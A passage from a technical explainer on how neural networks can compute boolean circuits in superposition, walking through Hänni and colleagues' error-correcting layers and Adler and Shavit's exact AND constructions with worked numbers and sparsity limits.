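Noise with a typical size of 0.13 exceeds 1/3 at about 0.8% of neurons, or two in a typical code. The theorem's proof doesn't allow for this, but the staircase changes gradually between its flat parts, so these neurons are off by only about 0.12 on average. This changes a feature's reading by about 0.001.

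### Collisions

Rounding can also go wrong without interference. If three active features share a neuron and have the same sign there, the correct total is 3 or −3, but the staircase stops at 2 or −2. Hänni and colleagues call this a collision. Two active features sharing a neuron don't cause this error, since the staircase can return −2, 0 and 2.

The expected number of neurons with three active features is at most about s^1.5/(6√d). The theorem assumes that s is below d^(1/3), which keeps this number below 1. In the example, which has four active features, about 1.5 neurons on average have two of them, and some neuron has three on about one input in a thousand. The three signs all agree a quarter of the time, so the staircase clips a total on about one input in 4,000. When this happens, a single neuron is wrong by 1, which shifts a reading by at most 1/250.

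Most of the output error comes from ordinary overlaps between codes, which rounding preserves. An absent feature's code shares one neuron, on average, with the codes of the four active features. That shifts its reading up or down by 1/250, so the typical output error is 0.004 again. The largest error among a million readings is about 0.03. In general the output error is of order √(s/d), and the theorem's bound includes an extra factor of log d.

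The readings are this accurate only if each readout divides by the size of its own code, or if all codes have exactly the same size. The proof divides every reading by the average size, √(d/s), and treats the difference as negligible. But code sizes vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 16 neurons around 250, so dividing by the average would put the reading of an active feature off by about 6%.

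The tolerance follows from the interference. A neuron connects to m/√(sd) features, so ε_in · √(m/√(sd)) has to stay below 1/3 with some room to spare. Apart from constants and logarithms, this means

ε_in < (sd)^(1/4)/√m.

The printed theorem has s^(1/4) in the denominator instead. That makes its condition stricter than necessary, so the theorem is still true as stated.

At the size of the example, the layer has little margin for error: a direct calculation puts the break-even point at a typical incoming error just above 0.005. Beyond that, misrounded neurons make the output less accurate than the input. An XOR gate would exceed this limit. Its readout is x + y − 2xy, so independent errors of 0.004 in the three readings produce an error of about 0.01. With 500,000 dimensions, the layer's own error falls to about 0.003 and the break-even point rises to about 0.008, which is just enough for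 an XOR.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) leaves open whether deeper trained networks contain anything like these layers.

### Assembling a deep circuit

Theorem 8 combines the two kinds of layer. It takes a circuit with m gates at each level and a depth L that may grow as any fixed power of m. A network of width Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) and depth 2L emulates this circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays s-sparse. Each level of the circuit goes through the same cycle:

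| Step | What happens | Error of each reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector | Holds the codes of at most s active features | Õ(√(s/d)) |
| AND layer | Computes the wanted ANDs | Õ(s/√d) |
| Gate readouts | Combine ANDs and single features into gate outputs, without neurons | Up to four times larger |
| Correction layer | Rounds each coordinate and writes the gate outputs in fresh codes | Õ(√(s/d)) |

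Each cycle returns the error to its starting size, so the error doesn't depend on the depth L. Only the probability of failure grows with depth, and it stays negligible because it is at most the sum of polynomially many negligible probabilities.

The error bound after the AND layer has a factor of s rather than √s because many ANDs can be true at once. With s active inputs, up to s(s − 1)/2 of the wanted ANDs can be true, even if at most s gates output 1. For example, an XOR gate with both inputs active outputs 0, but its readout uses an AND that equals 1.

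As with random groups, a second block of neurons has to carry the single features that OR and XOR need. The correction neurons can serve as this block.

The proof sketch in the main text relies on Theorem 2 for the AND layers. That theorem's proof has a gap, and its error bound is a fixed ε, which is too large for the correction layer. Theorem 11 gives the kind of bound the correction layer needs. With the two-ReLU ramp, this bound supports Theorem 8 for circuits in which each value feeds only a few gates. For fixed s, the Gaussian layer extends the result to any circuit, with depth 4L.

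The guarantee covers "all but a negligible fraction" of inputs because the proof fixes an input first and then draws the weights at random. For any fixed input, random weights fail with negligible probability, so the average fraction of inputs on which they fail is also negligible. Some choice of weights does at least as well as this average. If s grows as a power of m, there are too many sparse inputs to guarantee that one choice of weights works for all of them. There is such a choice when s is constant, or more generally when s is at most a power of log m.

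### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The chain holds together if the error after the AND layer is no larger than the correction layer can absorb. For fixed s, and without constants and logarithms, this means

1/√d ≤ d^(1/4)/√m.

Rearranging gives √m ≤ d^(3/4), so m can be at most d^1.5 and d must be at least m^(2/3).

Suppose the number of features in the example rises from a million to a billion, and the number of dimensions from 250,000 to 25 million. Each neuron then adds up 100 times as many readings (100,000), and the error in each reading is a tenth as large (0.0004). The sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number, so the two changes cancel and the noise at the neuron is still 0.13. A thousand times as many features therefore require 100 times as many dimensions, and 100 is 1,000 to the 2/3 power.

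Because the correction layer uses eight ReLUs per coordinate, it has fewer ReLUs than there are features only when the number of features is large. It has two million ReLUs for a million features and 200 million for a billion.

When the calculation includes s, the stated AND error requires a width of about m^(2/3)·s under the rederived tolerance, or m^(2/3)·s^(5/3) under the printed one. The theorem's width of m^(2/3)·s² is enough in either case.

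The length of the codes explains why the balance falls at d^1.5. Suppose each code has c neurons instead of √(d/s). A neuron then connects to mc/d features, so the layer can absorb errors up to about √(d/(mc)). Its own output error depends on how often codes overlap:

- If c is below √(d/s), overlaps with the active codes are uncommon, but a single one shifts a reading by 1/c. This error is within the tolerance if m is at most dc.
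- If c is above √(d/s), every reading has several overlaps, which partly cancel and leave an error of about √(s/d). This is within the tolerance if m is at most d²/(sc).

The first limit rises with c and the second falls. They meet at c = √(d/s), where m can reach d^1.5/√s. Hänni and colleagues use this length.

### Whether d^1.5 is a ceiling

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* derives the same scale by comparing the output error of Theorem 11 with the tolerance of Theorem 21. It calls the result a certificate for this design and says that it does not rule out better ones. The derivation takes both theorems as printed and assumes that the input condition of Theorem 11 holds. The corrected condition holds for m up to d^1.5/√s, so the correction does not change the scale.

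The paper also shows which part of the design can't be improved. If each of m features can be read to within δ when it is the only active one, and δ is below 1/2, then

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

For m much larger than d, this limit is about 1/√d. For a million features in 250,000 dimensions, δ must be at least 0.0017, and the correction layer's typical error of 0.004 is less than three times that minimum. To get far beyond d^1.5, a correction layer would have to recover the right bits despite much larger errors in some readings, because the readings can't be made much more accurate.

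The paper conjectures that such a layer exists for fixed s and up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The layer would accept readings with errors up to about √(d/m) and return scores of at least 3/4 for active features and at most 1/4 for absent ones. The next layer would also have to be able to use this layer's output. In an appendix, Hänni and colleagues likewise expect that a network can store and compute with about d² features, which they give as the information-theoretic limit.

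Short codes suggest how this could work. The limit m ≤ dc assumes that every reading has the largest possible error. But with short codes, nearly all absent features share no neuron with an active one, so their readings are exactly 0. A rough count of the errors that actually occur gives m up to d²/(sc) for short codes as well. If c is only a power of log m, that is nearly d². A few readings are then off by 1/c, which is far more than 1/√d, so a proof can no longer use a single worst-case error bound from layer to layer. Either the proof has to track how many readings are wrong, or the network has to restore exact bits with a threshold at every level, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

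## Exact circuits with a separate code for each output

Hänni and colleagues keep the errors in a deep network small by correcting them after every layer of gates. Adler and Shavit remove the errors completely, so each level of the circuit passes on a vector of exact zeros and ones. Their construction takes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs of m inputs and computes the whole list in a constant number of layers, as long as at most two inputs are active. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The network has O(√m′·log m′) neurons per layer and O(m′·log²m′) weights in total, and its width is within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound that Adler and Shavit prove. (They print the slightly smaller width √(m′·log m′) in places, but the proofs give √m′·log m′.)

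For a million ANDs, √m′·ln m′ is about 14,000 neurons, before multiplying by a large constant factor. A naive layer with one neuron per listed AND has a million.

### Short random codes

The encoding is again a random matrix C of ones and zeros, but its codes are much shorter than those in the random-group and correction layers, where code length grows roughly as √d. The width d is of order √m·log m and the connection probability p is of order log m/d, so a feature's code has about log m neurons. With a million features and all constants set to 1, d is 13,816, p is 0.001 and the average code has about 14 neurons.

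A second matrix, D, decodes the vector by averaging over each feature's code. If only one feature is active, its decoded value is 1, and the value for any other feature is the fraction of its code shared with the active one. In the example, only about 1.4% of pairs of codes share a neuron, and one shared neuron gives a false reading of about 1/14. With high probability, no two codes share more than a constant number of neurons, so all false readings are O(1/log m). A threshold at 1/2 would then recover every feature exactly.

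The network can't apply this threshold to the decoded features, because that would take a ReLU for each of the m features and its ReLUs can act only on the d numbers of an encoded vector. Each layer therefore decodes, rearranges and re-encodes the features in a single linear map, and the network removes the noise afterwards.

### Moving features to new codes

The simplest task of this kind is a permutation, which moves each feature's value to a different feature and involves no logic. If b is the list of feature values and P is the permutation matrix, the layer receives Cb and should return C(Pb). Adler and Shavit multiply the incoming vector by the d × d matrix CPD, which gives

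CPD·Cb = C(Pb) + C(Pe), where e = DCb − b.

The first term is the right answer. The second is noise from the false readings, e.

In the example, each neuron connects to about 1,000 features. When two features are active, about 28 of those have a false reading of around 1/14, so the noise at a neuron averages about 2, enough to hide a signal of 1. Widening the layer to 39,000 neurons while keeping the codes at 14 neurons reduces the average to 1/4, because each neuron connects to fewer features and each of those is less likely to share a neuron with an active one. This count and this probability both fall in proportion to 1/d, so the noise is O(m·log²m/d²), and a width of order √m·log m can make it as small as necessary. Thresholding the d coordinates then restores the exact encoding C(Pb), except at neurons shared by two active codes, where it returns 1 instead of 2.

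The false readings are never negative, so they don't cancel as the signed errors in the correction layer do, but nearly all of them are exactly zero. Adler and Shavit count how many readings are wrong instead of assuming the largest error for all of them, so they can allow individual errors of order 1/log m and still reach a width close to √m.

### ANDs that share no inputs

Replacing the permutation with ANDs requires a nonlinear step in the middle. In the simplest case each input appears in at most one AND on the list, so a million ANDs use two million inputs. If x₀ is the encoded input, the network computes

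x₁ = ReLU(C′₁D₁ · ReLU(C₀D₀x₀ − 1)).

| Matrix | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | m × d | Estimates each input feature by averaging over its code |
| C₀ | d × m | Writes both inputs of each AND onto that AND's own code |
| D₁ | m′ × d | Estimates each AND by averaging over its code |
| C′₁ | d × m′ | Writes each AND onto a fresh random code |

The matrix C₀ sends both inputs of each AND to the same neurons. Each AND has a random code of about log m′ neurons, called its output channel, and the columns of C₀ for its two inputs both equal this code. Each neuron in the channel is therefore a copy of the naive AND neuron for that pair, except that it also belongs to about a thousand other channels.

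In the random-group layer, by contrast, each input has one code for all its ANDs. Adler and Shavit call such codes input channels.

The finished network stores only the d × d products C₀D₀ and C′₁D₁, as in the earlier constructions. For a million ANDs and 14,000 neurons, D₁ and C′₁ have about 14 billion entries each, while C′₁D₁ has about 190 million.

### One AND by hand

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) illustrates the idea with a layer that computes "3 AND 6", "2 AND 4" and one other AND. The paper also reports output channels in small trained networks. The following example uses "3 AND 6" and "2 AND 4", with 16 neurons and a four-neuron code for each AND.

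| Code | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Feature 2 | 3, 5, 8, 12 |
| Feature 3 | 1, 5, 9, 14 |
| Feature 4 | 4, 6, 11, 13 |
| Feature 6 | 2, 7, 10, 16 |
| Output channel of "3 AND 6" | 4, 7, 10, 15 |
| Output channel of "2 AND 4" | 1, 7, 12, 13 |
| Fresh code of "3 AND 6" | 3, 6, 11, 16 |
| Fresh code of "2 AND 4" | 2, 5, 9, 14 |

The next table shows the network's values for two inputs. In the first, "3 AND 6" is true. In the second, only one input of each AND is active, so both ANDs are false. Neurons not listed are at 0. The threshold steps turn values up to 1/4 into 0 and values of 3/4 or more into 1.

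| Step | Features 3 and 6 active | Features 4 and 6 active |
|---|---|---|
| Decode with D₀ | 3 and 6 read 1, 2 reads 1/4, 4 reads 0 | 4 and 6 read 1, 2 and 3 read 0 |
| Apply C₀, subtract 1, apply ReLU | Neurons 4, 10 and 15 at 1, neuron 7 at 5/4 | Neuron 7 at 1 |
| Threshold | Neurons 4, 7, 10 and 15 at 1 | Neuron 7 at 1 |
| Decode with D₁ | "3 AND 6" reads 1, "2 AND 4" reads 1/4 | Both ANDs read 1/4 |
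| Re-encode with C′₁ | Neurons 3, 6, 11 and 16 at 1; neurons 2, 5, 9 and 14 at 1/4 | All eight of these neurons at 1/4 |
| Threshold | Neurons 3, 6, 11 and 16 at 1 | All neurons at 0 |

When features 4 and 6 are active, neuron 7 receives one active input from each of its two channels. It outputs 1, as it would for a true AND, so no threshold on that neuron could remove the error. Averaging over the output channel reduces this false 1 to 1/4, because the other three neurons are at 0. Re-encoding then writes the 1/4 reading onto neurons where it is small enough to remove. This is why the network decodes and re-encodes a second time, even though the output channels already hold the encoded answer.

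### Two kinds of noise

The example contains both kinds of noise that Adler and Shavit have to bound. Decoding noise comes from false readings of the inputs, such as the 1/4 for feature 2. Overlap noise comes from neurons like neuron 7, which receives two active inputs that aren't paired in any AND.

They rely on the inner ReLU to remove the decoding noise. Its bias of −1 removes the noise at neurons with no active input, provided the noise there is below 1. But a neuron with one active input receives 1 plus the noise, so the noise remains after the bias subtracts 1. The extra threshold removes it. This step is possible because the vector is still encoded at that point and has only d entries.

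The outer ReLU again relies on thresholding to remove the overlap noise, because it has no bias in the formula and would otherwise let small positive values through.

We can estimate the missing constant from the decoding noise. With a million ANDs and 13,816 neurons, each neuron belongs to about 1,000 output channels and so receives about 2,000 inputs. Each absent input reads 0.002 on average when two others are active, so the noise averages 4. Reducing it to 1/4 takes four times as many neurons, or about 55,000. The noise at the worst neuron is well above the average, so a guarantee for every input requires still more neurons. The codes also have to be longer than 14 neurons on average, because at that length about one random code in a million has no neurons.

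### How many ANDs an input enters

A general list can use the same input many times. Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs that depend on it. An output depends on an input if switching that input changes the output for some setting of the other inputs. In a list of ANDs, an input's feature influence is the number of ANDs that contain it. Adler and Shavit expect low influence to be common in real models.

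A network can't compute some functions in superposition when an input has high influence. If one input appears in half of the ORs on a list, switching it on makes half the outputs true, and a superposed vector can't represent that many active features. One active input can't make any AND true, so high influence affects only how the network should compute ANDs.

With output channels, an input that appears in t ANDs has a column in C₀ that combines t channels, or about t·log m′ neurons. Suppose two such inputs are active and no AND pairs them. Their columns overlap by chance in about

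(t·log m′)²/d = t²·log m′/√m′

neurons when d = √m′·log m′, and each of these neurons gives a false 1. A true AND activates about log m′ neurons. The two numbers are equal when t = m′^(1/4), and above that influence the false 1s outnumber the true ones.

For a million ANDs, the dividing line is an influence of about 32. Two inputs with 32 ANDs each have columns of about 440 neurons, which share about 14 neurons by chance, roughly the length of a true AND's code. If they had 100 ANDs each, their columns would share about 140 neurons, ten times that length.

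Decoding and re-encoding can tolerate the false 1s up to t = m′^(1/4). After both steps, the overlap noise at a neuron averages about t²·m′·log³m′/d³. At this limit and the formula's width, the noise is about 1, and doubling the width divides it by eight. Above the limit, the width must be of order t^(2/3)·m′^(1/3)·log m′ to keep the noise constant. Inputs with 1,000 ANDs each would need ten times as many neurons as inputs at the limit.

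Adler and Shavit avoid that problem by classifying inputs as light or heavy, depending on which side of the threshold they fall, and using separate neurons for different kinds of AND. An AND of a heavy and a light input belongs to one of two parts, depending on whether the heavy input is super heavy, meaning it appears in more than √m′ ANDs. For a million ANDs, the four parts are as follows.

| ANDs in the part | Influence of the inputs | Method |
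|---|---|---|
| Two light inputs | Both at most 31 | Output channels |
| Two heavy inputs | Both 32 or more | Input channels |
| One light and one heavy | At most 31, and 32 to 1,000 | Light input routed into the heavy input's channel |
| One light and one super heavy | At most 31, and more than 1,000 | Very large channel for the super-heavy input, with a gate |

An input may be needed in more than one part, so the previous level's matrix C′₁ copies it to each part that uses it. At the start of the network, an extra decoding and re-encoding step makes these copies. Using four parts multiplies the width by at most four, which doesn't change its growth rate. Together, the parts handle every level of influence, including the middle range that the targeted AND layer of Hänni and colleagues did not handle.

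### Two heavy inputs

For ANDs of two heavy inputs, the network uses input channels, in which each input connects to each neuron with probability m′^(−1/4), regardless of which ANDs it appears in. This is the random-group layer with p close to 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. With a million ANDs, the probability is about 0.03, each input connects to about 440 neurons, and two inputs share about 14 of them.

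One input channel serves every AND that the input enters, so its length doesn't grow with the input's influence. But it is about 32 times as long as a single output channel, so the method works only if there are few inputs. The list has 2m′ places for inputs, and each heavy input fills more than m′^(1/4) of them, so there are fewer than 2m′^(3/4) heavy inputs, or about 63,000 for a million ANDs. A neuron connects to at most about 2,000 heavy inputs. Both this number and the decoding noise are the same as with output channels in the single-use case.

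If the two million inputs of the single-use case had input channels instead, each neuron would connect to about 63,000 of them, and the decoding noise would average about 126 rather than 4.

The proof requires only the average influence, not every input's influence, to exceed m′^(1/4). The input-channel method can handle a list that meets this condition without splitting it.

### One heavy and one light input

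A mixed list can have a few inputs with very high influence and many with influence 1. There are then too many inputs to use input channels, and the high-influence inputs interfere too much in output channels.

If a heavy input appears in at most √m′ ANDs, Adler and Shavit give it an input channel as before and route its light partners into that channel. Each light input connects with probability m′^(−1/4) to each neuron that at least one of its heavy partners connects to, and to no other neurons. It therefore shares about log m′ neurons with each heavy partner and stays out of the channels of other heavy inputs.

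For a million ANDs, the heavy inputs at a given neuron have at most about 32,000 light partners in total, about 1,000 of which connect to the neuron. These numbers stay close to their averages because no single heavy input has more than 1,000 partners.

The upper limit on influence is necessary. If one heavy input were paired with a million light ones, about 32,000 of the light inputs would connect to each neuron in the heavy input's channel. The decoding noise would average about 63 in that channel and zero outside it.

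A super-heavy input therefore needs a much larger channel, so that its partners can spread out. It connects to a fraction 1/γ of the neurons in its part, where γ is a constant. Each light input connects to each neuron with probability 2γ/√m′. With γ = 10 and 13,816 neurons, a super-heavy input connects to about 1,400 neurons and a light input to about 280, and they share about 28.

A larger γ reduces one kind of error. Suppose a super-heavy input and a light input are active, and the list also pairs the light input with another super-heavy input that is inactive. The AND of this second pair is false, but about 1/γ of the neurons used to read it will be active by chance, so its readout is about 0.1 when γ is 10.

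But γ also increases the decoding noise, because it lengthens each light input's code. With a million light inputs and γ = 10, about 20,000 of them connect to each neuron, and the noise averages 40 at the formula's width. Reducing it to 1/4 takes about 175,000 neurons for this part alone. The constant is therefore more than ten even before allowing for the worst neuron.

Super-heavy inputs add no decoding noise. There are at most 2√m′ of them, so the input encoding can give each one its own neurons without changing the growth rate of the total number of neurons. No other input uses those neurons, so the value read for each super-heavy input is exact.

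### The gate for two super-heavy inputs

Two super-heavy inputs share about 1/γ² of the neurons in the part. If both are active, all of these shared neurons give false 1s. With γ = 10 and 13,816 neurons, this produces about 140 false 1s, and the number grows in proportion to d, while a true AND activates only about log m′ neurons. Decoding and re-encoding can't remove that much overlap noise.

Adler and Shavit add a gate, called detect-two-active-heavies, that shuts down the whole part in this case. One neuron can detect the case. The readings of the super-heavy inputs are exact, so their sum is the number that are active, and ReLU(number − 1) is 1 if there are two and 0 otherwise. The next layer can subtract a large multiple of this value from every neuron in the part, which sets them all to 0.

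Shutting down the part doesn't make any output wrong. At most two inputs are active, so if both are super heavy, no light input is active and every mixed AND is false. If the list includes the AND of the two super-heavy inputs, the part for two heavy inputs computes it.

### Thresholding to exact bits

The threshold takes two ReLU steps for each coordinate z of an encoded vector:

y = ReLU(z − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

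If z is at most 1/4, y is 0 and the result is exactly 0. If z is at least 3/4, y is at least 1/2 and the result is exactly 1. In between, the result rises linearly. The two ReLUs therefore give exact bits only outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4, although Adler and Shavit describe the operation as a cut at 1/2. They can make the noise provably smaller than any fixed constant, including 1/4.

The noise is never negative, so a coordinate that should be 1 never falls below 1. A steeper ramp from 3/4 to 1 would also work and would tolerate three times as much noise.

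The first threshold step can merge with the ReLU before it, since ReLU(ReLU(z) − 1/4) equals ReLU(z − 1/4). The final "1 −" is linear, so the next weight matrix and its bias can absorb it. In the single-use case, one level of ANDs then takes four ReLU layers, two for each round of decoding and encoding.

Thresholding makes the encoded vector exact, but decoding it can still give absent features false readings of order 1/log m′, which the next level has to remove again. These errors can't build up across levels because they depend only on the codes and the active features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the construction's near-quadratic capacity to thresholding after each stage.

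### Testing the random draw

A random draw of the codes provably works with high probability, here at least 1 − 1/m^c for any constant c chosen in advance. To detect a failed draw, the builder activates every pair of inputs in turn and compares the network's output with the right answer. If any pair fails, the builder draws new codes. Failures are rare, so redrawing adds little to the expected construction time. The test is long, since two million inputs have about two trillion pairs, but its running time grows only polynomially in m.

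The finished network has fixed weights and is correct on every allowed input. Each level can have its own test because the levels before it always output exact codes, so adding levels increases neither the error nor the chance of failure. In Theorem 8 of Hänni and colleagues, by contrast, the bound on the chance of failure grows with depth.

The limit of two active inputs makes this less useful for deep circuits of ANDs. Two active inputs form only one pair, so at most one AND on a list of distinct pairs can be true. A second level containing only ANDs would receive at most one active feature and always output 0. Deeper circuits of ANDs need more active features, which Adler and Shavit allow, but the extra width required grows exponentially with s.

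## How sparse the activity has to be

All the constructions fail if too many features are active at once, but their limits are very different. Hänni and colleagues hold the number of active features, s, fixed in their one-layer theorems and let it grow in their theorem on deep circuits. Adler and Shavit prove their main theorem for two active inputs and then extend it to more.

| Construction | Assumption about s | Growth of the width with s | Inputs covered |
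|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, random groups | Fixed | About s³ | Every input |
| One layer, Gaussian weights | Fixed, with exactly s active | About s³ | Every input |
| Alternating AND and correction layers | At most s ones at every level, with s below d^(1/3) | s² | All but a negligible fraction |
| Input and output channels | At most 2 | Not applicable | Every input |
| Input and output channels, many copies | At most of order log m′ | s·2ˢ | Every input |

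The bound Õ(1/ε²) treats s as a constant, so it doesn't show how the width grows with s. With three active features out of a million, the random-group layer needed about 515,000 neurons for a worst error of 0.1. The width grows with the cube of s, so ten active features would need about 19 million neurons, still far fewer than the naive layer's 5 × 10¹¹. With 1,000 features, going from three active to ten raises the width from 250,000 to about nine million, while the naive layer needs only 499,500.

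The deep construction has width m^(2/3)·s², so it has fewer neurons than features only if s is below m^(1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit is 10 for a million features and about 32 for a billion. The other condition, that s be below d^(1/3), is then already met. With the correction layer's corrected tolerance, a width of m^(2/3)·s is enough, and both limits on s rise to m^(1/3), or 100 for a million features.

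The cube-root limit on s is a design choice. It limits how often the staircase clips the total of three active features that share a neuron. A staircase from −3 to 3 takes 12 ReLUs per coordinate instead of eight, but it fails only when four active features share a neuron. The expected number of such neurons is about s²/(24d), so s could approach √d.

### Giving each pair its own copy

Most of Adler and Shavit's network works for any constant number of active inputs. The exception is the gate that shuts down one part of the network when two super-heavy inputs are active. If a light input is also active, its AND with one of them may be true, and the gate wrongly sets that AND to 0.

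Their solution uses the same set of network copies as their method for ANDs of many inputs. For every pair of active features, at least one copy contains that pair and no other active feature. The copies come in twos, and each input goes into one of the two at random. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are active. With probability 1/4, feature 2 lands in the same copy as feature 1 and feature 3 lands in the other, so features 1 and 2 are the only active features in their copy. Each copy computes only the ANDs whose inputs it contains, and a detector sets all of a copy's outputs to 0 if three features are active in that copy. The network then adds up each AND's results across the copies and caps the sum at 1.

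With s active features, a split isolates a given pair with probability 1/2^(s−1), because one particular feature must fall on the same side as feature 1 and the other s − 2 must fall on the opposite side. The splits must isolate every pair in every set of s features, so the number of copies is of order s·2ˢ·log m. The last column below gives the number of copies at which the expected number of pairs that no split isolates falls below 1.

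| Active features | Chance that one split isolates a pair | s·2ˢ·ln m for m = 1,000,000 | Copies by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 332 | 284 |
| 10 | 1/512 | About 141,000 | About 130,000 |

These factors are large enough to cancel the savings at realistic sizes. For a list of a million ANDs on a million inputs, each copy contains both inputs of about a quarter of the ANDs and needs about 6,200 neurons with all constants set to 1. Together, the copies need 1.8 million neurons for three active features (s = 3) and about 800 million for ten (s = 10), while the naive layer needs only a million. The copies start to use fewer neurons than the naive layer at about five million ANDs for s = 3 and 20 trillion for s = 10, and realistic constants raise both thresholds.

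Adler and Shavit list the exponential growth as a limitation, but it comes from splitting the inputs in half. If each copy instead contains each input with probability 2/s, a pair is alone in a copy with probability

(2/s)²·(1 − 2/s)^(s−2),

which falls only as 1/s². The number of copies then grows as s³·log m. For ten active features out of a million, about 19,000 copies are enough, and each contains only 4% of the ANDs. The break-even point drops from 20 trillion ANDs to about 20 billion. Each copy still needs a detector for more than two active features.

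### Keeping every level sparse

In a deep circuit, each level's outputs are the next level's inputs, so activity must be sparse at every level, not only at the input. The universal AND turns s active features into s(s − 1)/2, so applying it repeatedly to four active features gives 6, 15, 105, 5,460 and then about 15 million. Nearly all of these are duplicates, since four features have only 11 different ANDs of two or more inputs. A circuit that computes only the ANDs it needs avoids this growth. If each feature enters at most t ANDs, s active features make at most st/2 of them true.

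OR gates spread activity faster. In a level with as many two-input gates as features, each feature feeds two gates on average, so one active feature typically makes two ORs true. If three features in a million are active at the start, more than half of the gates in a randomly wired circuit of ORs are active after 18 levels. In a circuit of ANDs, the activity dies out almost at once. An equal mixture of ANDs and ORs keeps the average activity constant, because if a fraction f of the inputs is active, an AND is true with probability f² and an OR with probability 2f − f², and these average to f.

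Gates such as NOT and NOR cause a different problem, because they output 1 when their inputs are 0. If three features are active and each feeds two gates, at least 999,994 gates in a level of a million NORs output 1. In the earlier correction layer example, each neuron connects to about 1,000 features. If nearly all of them were active, the sum of their signs would typically be around 32 or −32, and the staircase would clip it to 2 or −2.

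The circuit can avoid these 1s by storing complements. Instead of "a NOR b", it stores "a OR b", and the next gate is changed to match. For example, "(a NOR b) AND c" becomes "c but not (a OR b)". This works for any circuit of two-input gates. Each stored bit records whether a gate's value differs from its value when all the circuit's inputs are 0. Every gate then becomes another two-input gate that outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0, so the circuit keeps the same size and depth. If the final output is stored as a complement, its original value can be read out as 1 minus the stored bit's reading, with the same error.

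After this rewriting, a circuit is sparse if the active inputs change at most s gate values at each level. Some circuits fail this test, such as one with a level of running parities, where output k is 1 if an odd number of the first k features are active. All m outputs are 0 when no features are active, and all are 1 when only feature 1 is active. Whichever outputs the circuit complements, the numbers of ones in these two cases add up to m, so at least one case has m/2 or more. To stay sparse, a circuit would have to reach the same final result without this level.

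### Every allowed input, or almost every one

Hänni and colleagues fix the input before drawing the weights, so their guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the input without seeing the weights. An adversary who has seen the weights can search for an input on which they fail.

To rule out such inputs, the proof uses a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all allowed inputs. If the sum is below 1, some choice of weights works for every input. With a million features, there are about 4 × 10²² inputs with four active features and about 10⁴⁴² with 100. If the weights fail on each input with the negligible probability e^(−(ln m)²), which is about 10⁻⁸³ for a million features, the sum stays below 1 when up to 16 features can be active, but not 17.

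Hänni and colleagues point out that stricter parameters can reduce the failure probability to e^(−(ln m)^c) for any fixed c, which extends the guarantee to s as large as a power of log m. If s grows as a power of m, even m^0.1, the number of inputs eventually grows faster than this probability shrinks, whatever the value of c. The union bound then can't rule out bad inputs, though some choice of weights may still have none.

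A single layer must also be wider to work for every input. For one input fixed in advance, the widths of the random-group and Gaussian layers grow only as about s². Covering all of the roughly m^s inputs requires the exponent in the failure probability to grow in proportion to s·ln m, which adds the third factor of s.

Adler and Shavit's guarantee covers every input, but it is harder to test when more than two features are active. The builder can still check each copy on all pairs of inputs. But with ten of a million features active, checking directly that the copies isolate every pair would require going through about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of features, so in practice the builder relies on the probability calculation for this step.

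### Exceeding the limit

A layer built for one value of s may receive inputs with more active features. The earlier random-group layer had 16,000 neurons for 1,000 features, with p = 0.05 and at most three active, and a threshold of 0.85 separated true ANDs from false ones. The same error formulas give its mean readings when more features are active:

| Active features | Both members of the pair active | One active | Neither active |
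|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 3.40 | 2.45 | 1.58 |

With ten active features, 45 ANDs are true, and about five false ones also exceed the threshold on a typical input. With 18 active features, the mean reading for a pair with one active member reaches the threshold, so roughly half of the 17,676 such pairs give a false positive, compared with 153 true ANDs.

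Much of this failure comes from the fixed threshold. The means for true ANDs and for pairs with one active member always differ by 0.95, so a threshold that rises by 0.05 for each additional active feature would still separate most of them with 18 active features. Such a threshold is easy to set in this layer because each input has its own coordinate, and the coordinates sum to the number of active features. The random variation around the means would remain, and it grows with the square root of that number.

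### Dropping the limit altogether

Adler and Shavit report a link, which they credit to the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, between sparsity and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. If a single layer could compute any m′ pairwise ANDs with o(m′/log m′) neurons and no limit on active inputs, the conjecture would be false. (The o means that the width becomes a vanishing fraction of m′/log m′.)

Two boolean vectors are orthogonal if their AND is false at every position. The orthogonal vectors conjecture, as stated in *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026), is that for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm can decide in time O(n^(2−δ)) whether two sets of n boolean vectors of length c·log n contain an orthogonal pair, one from each set. If this is true, no algorithm is much faster than checking all n² pairs. In *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture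 for Branching Programs and Formulas*, Kane and Williams (2017) prove the conjecture for those two restricted models of computation. They note that the best known lower bounds for several standard problems, such as computing the edit distance between two strings, depend on the general conjecture.

The conjecture was still open in November 2026, but it had lost its main support. It is implied by the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that, roughly, testing whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes almost as long as trying every assignment. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the implication doesn't hold in reverse, so the refutation doesn't give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors. The best known algorithm takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)), which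 approaches n² as c grows. Chukhin also proves a version of the conjecture for circuits of any fixed depth, with vectors whose length is a sufficiently large power of log n.

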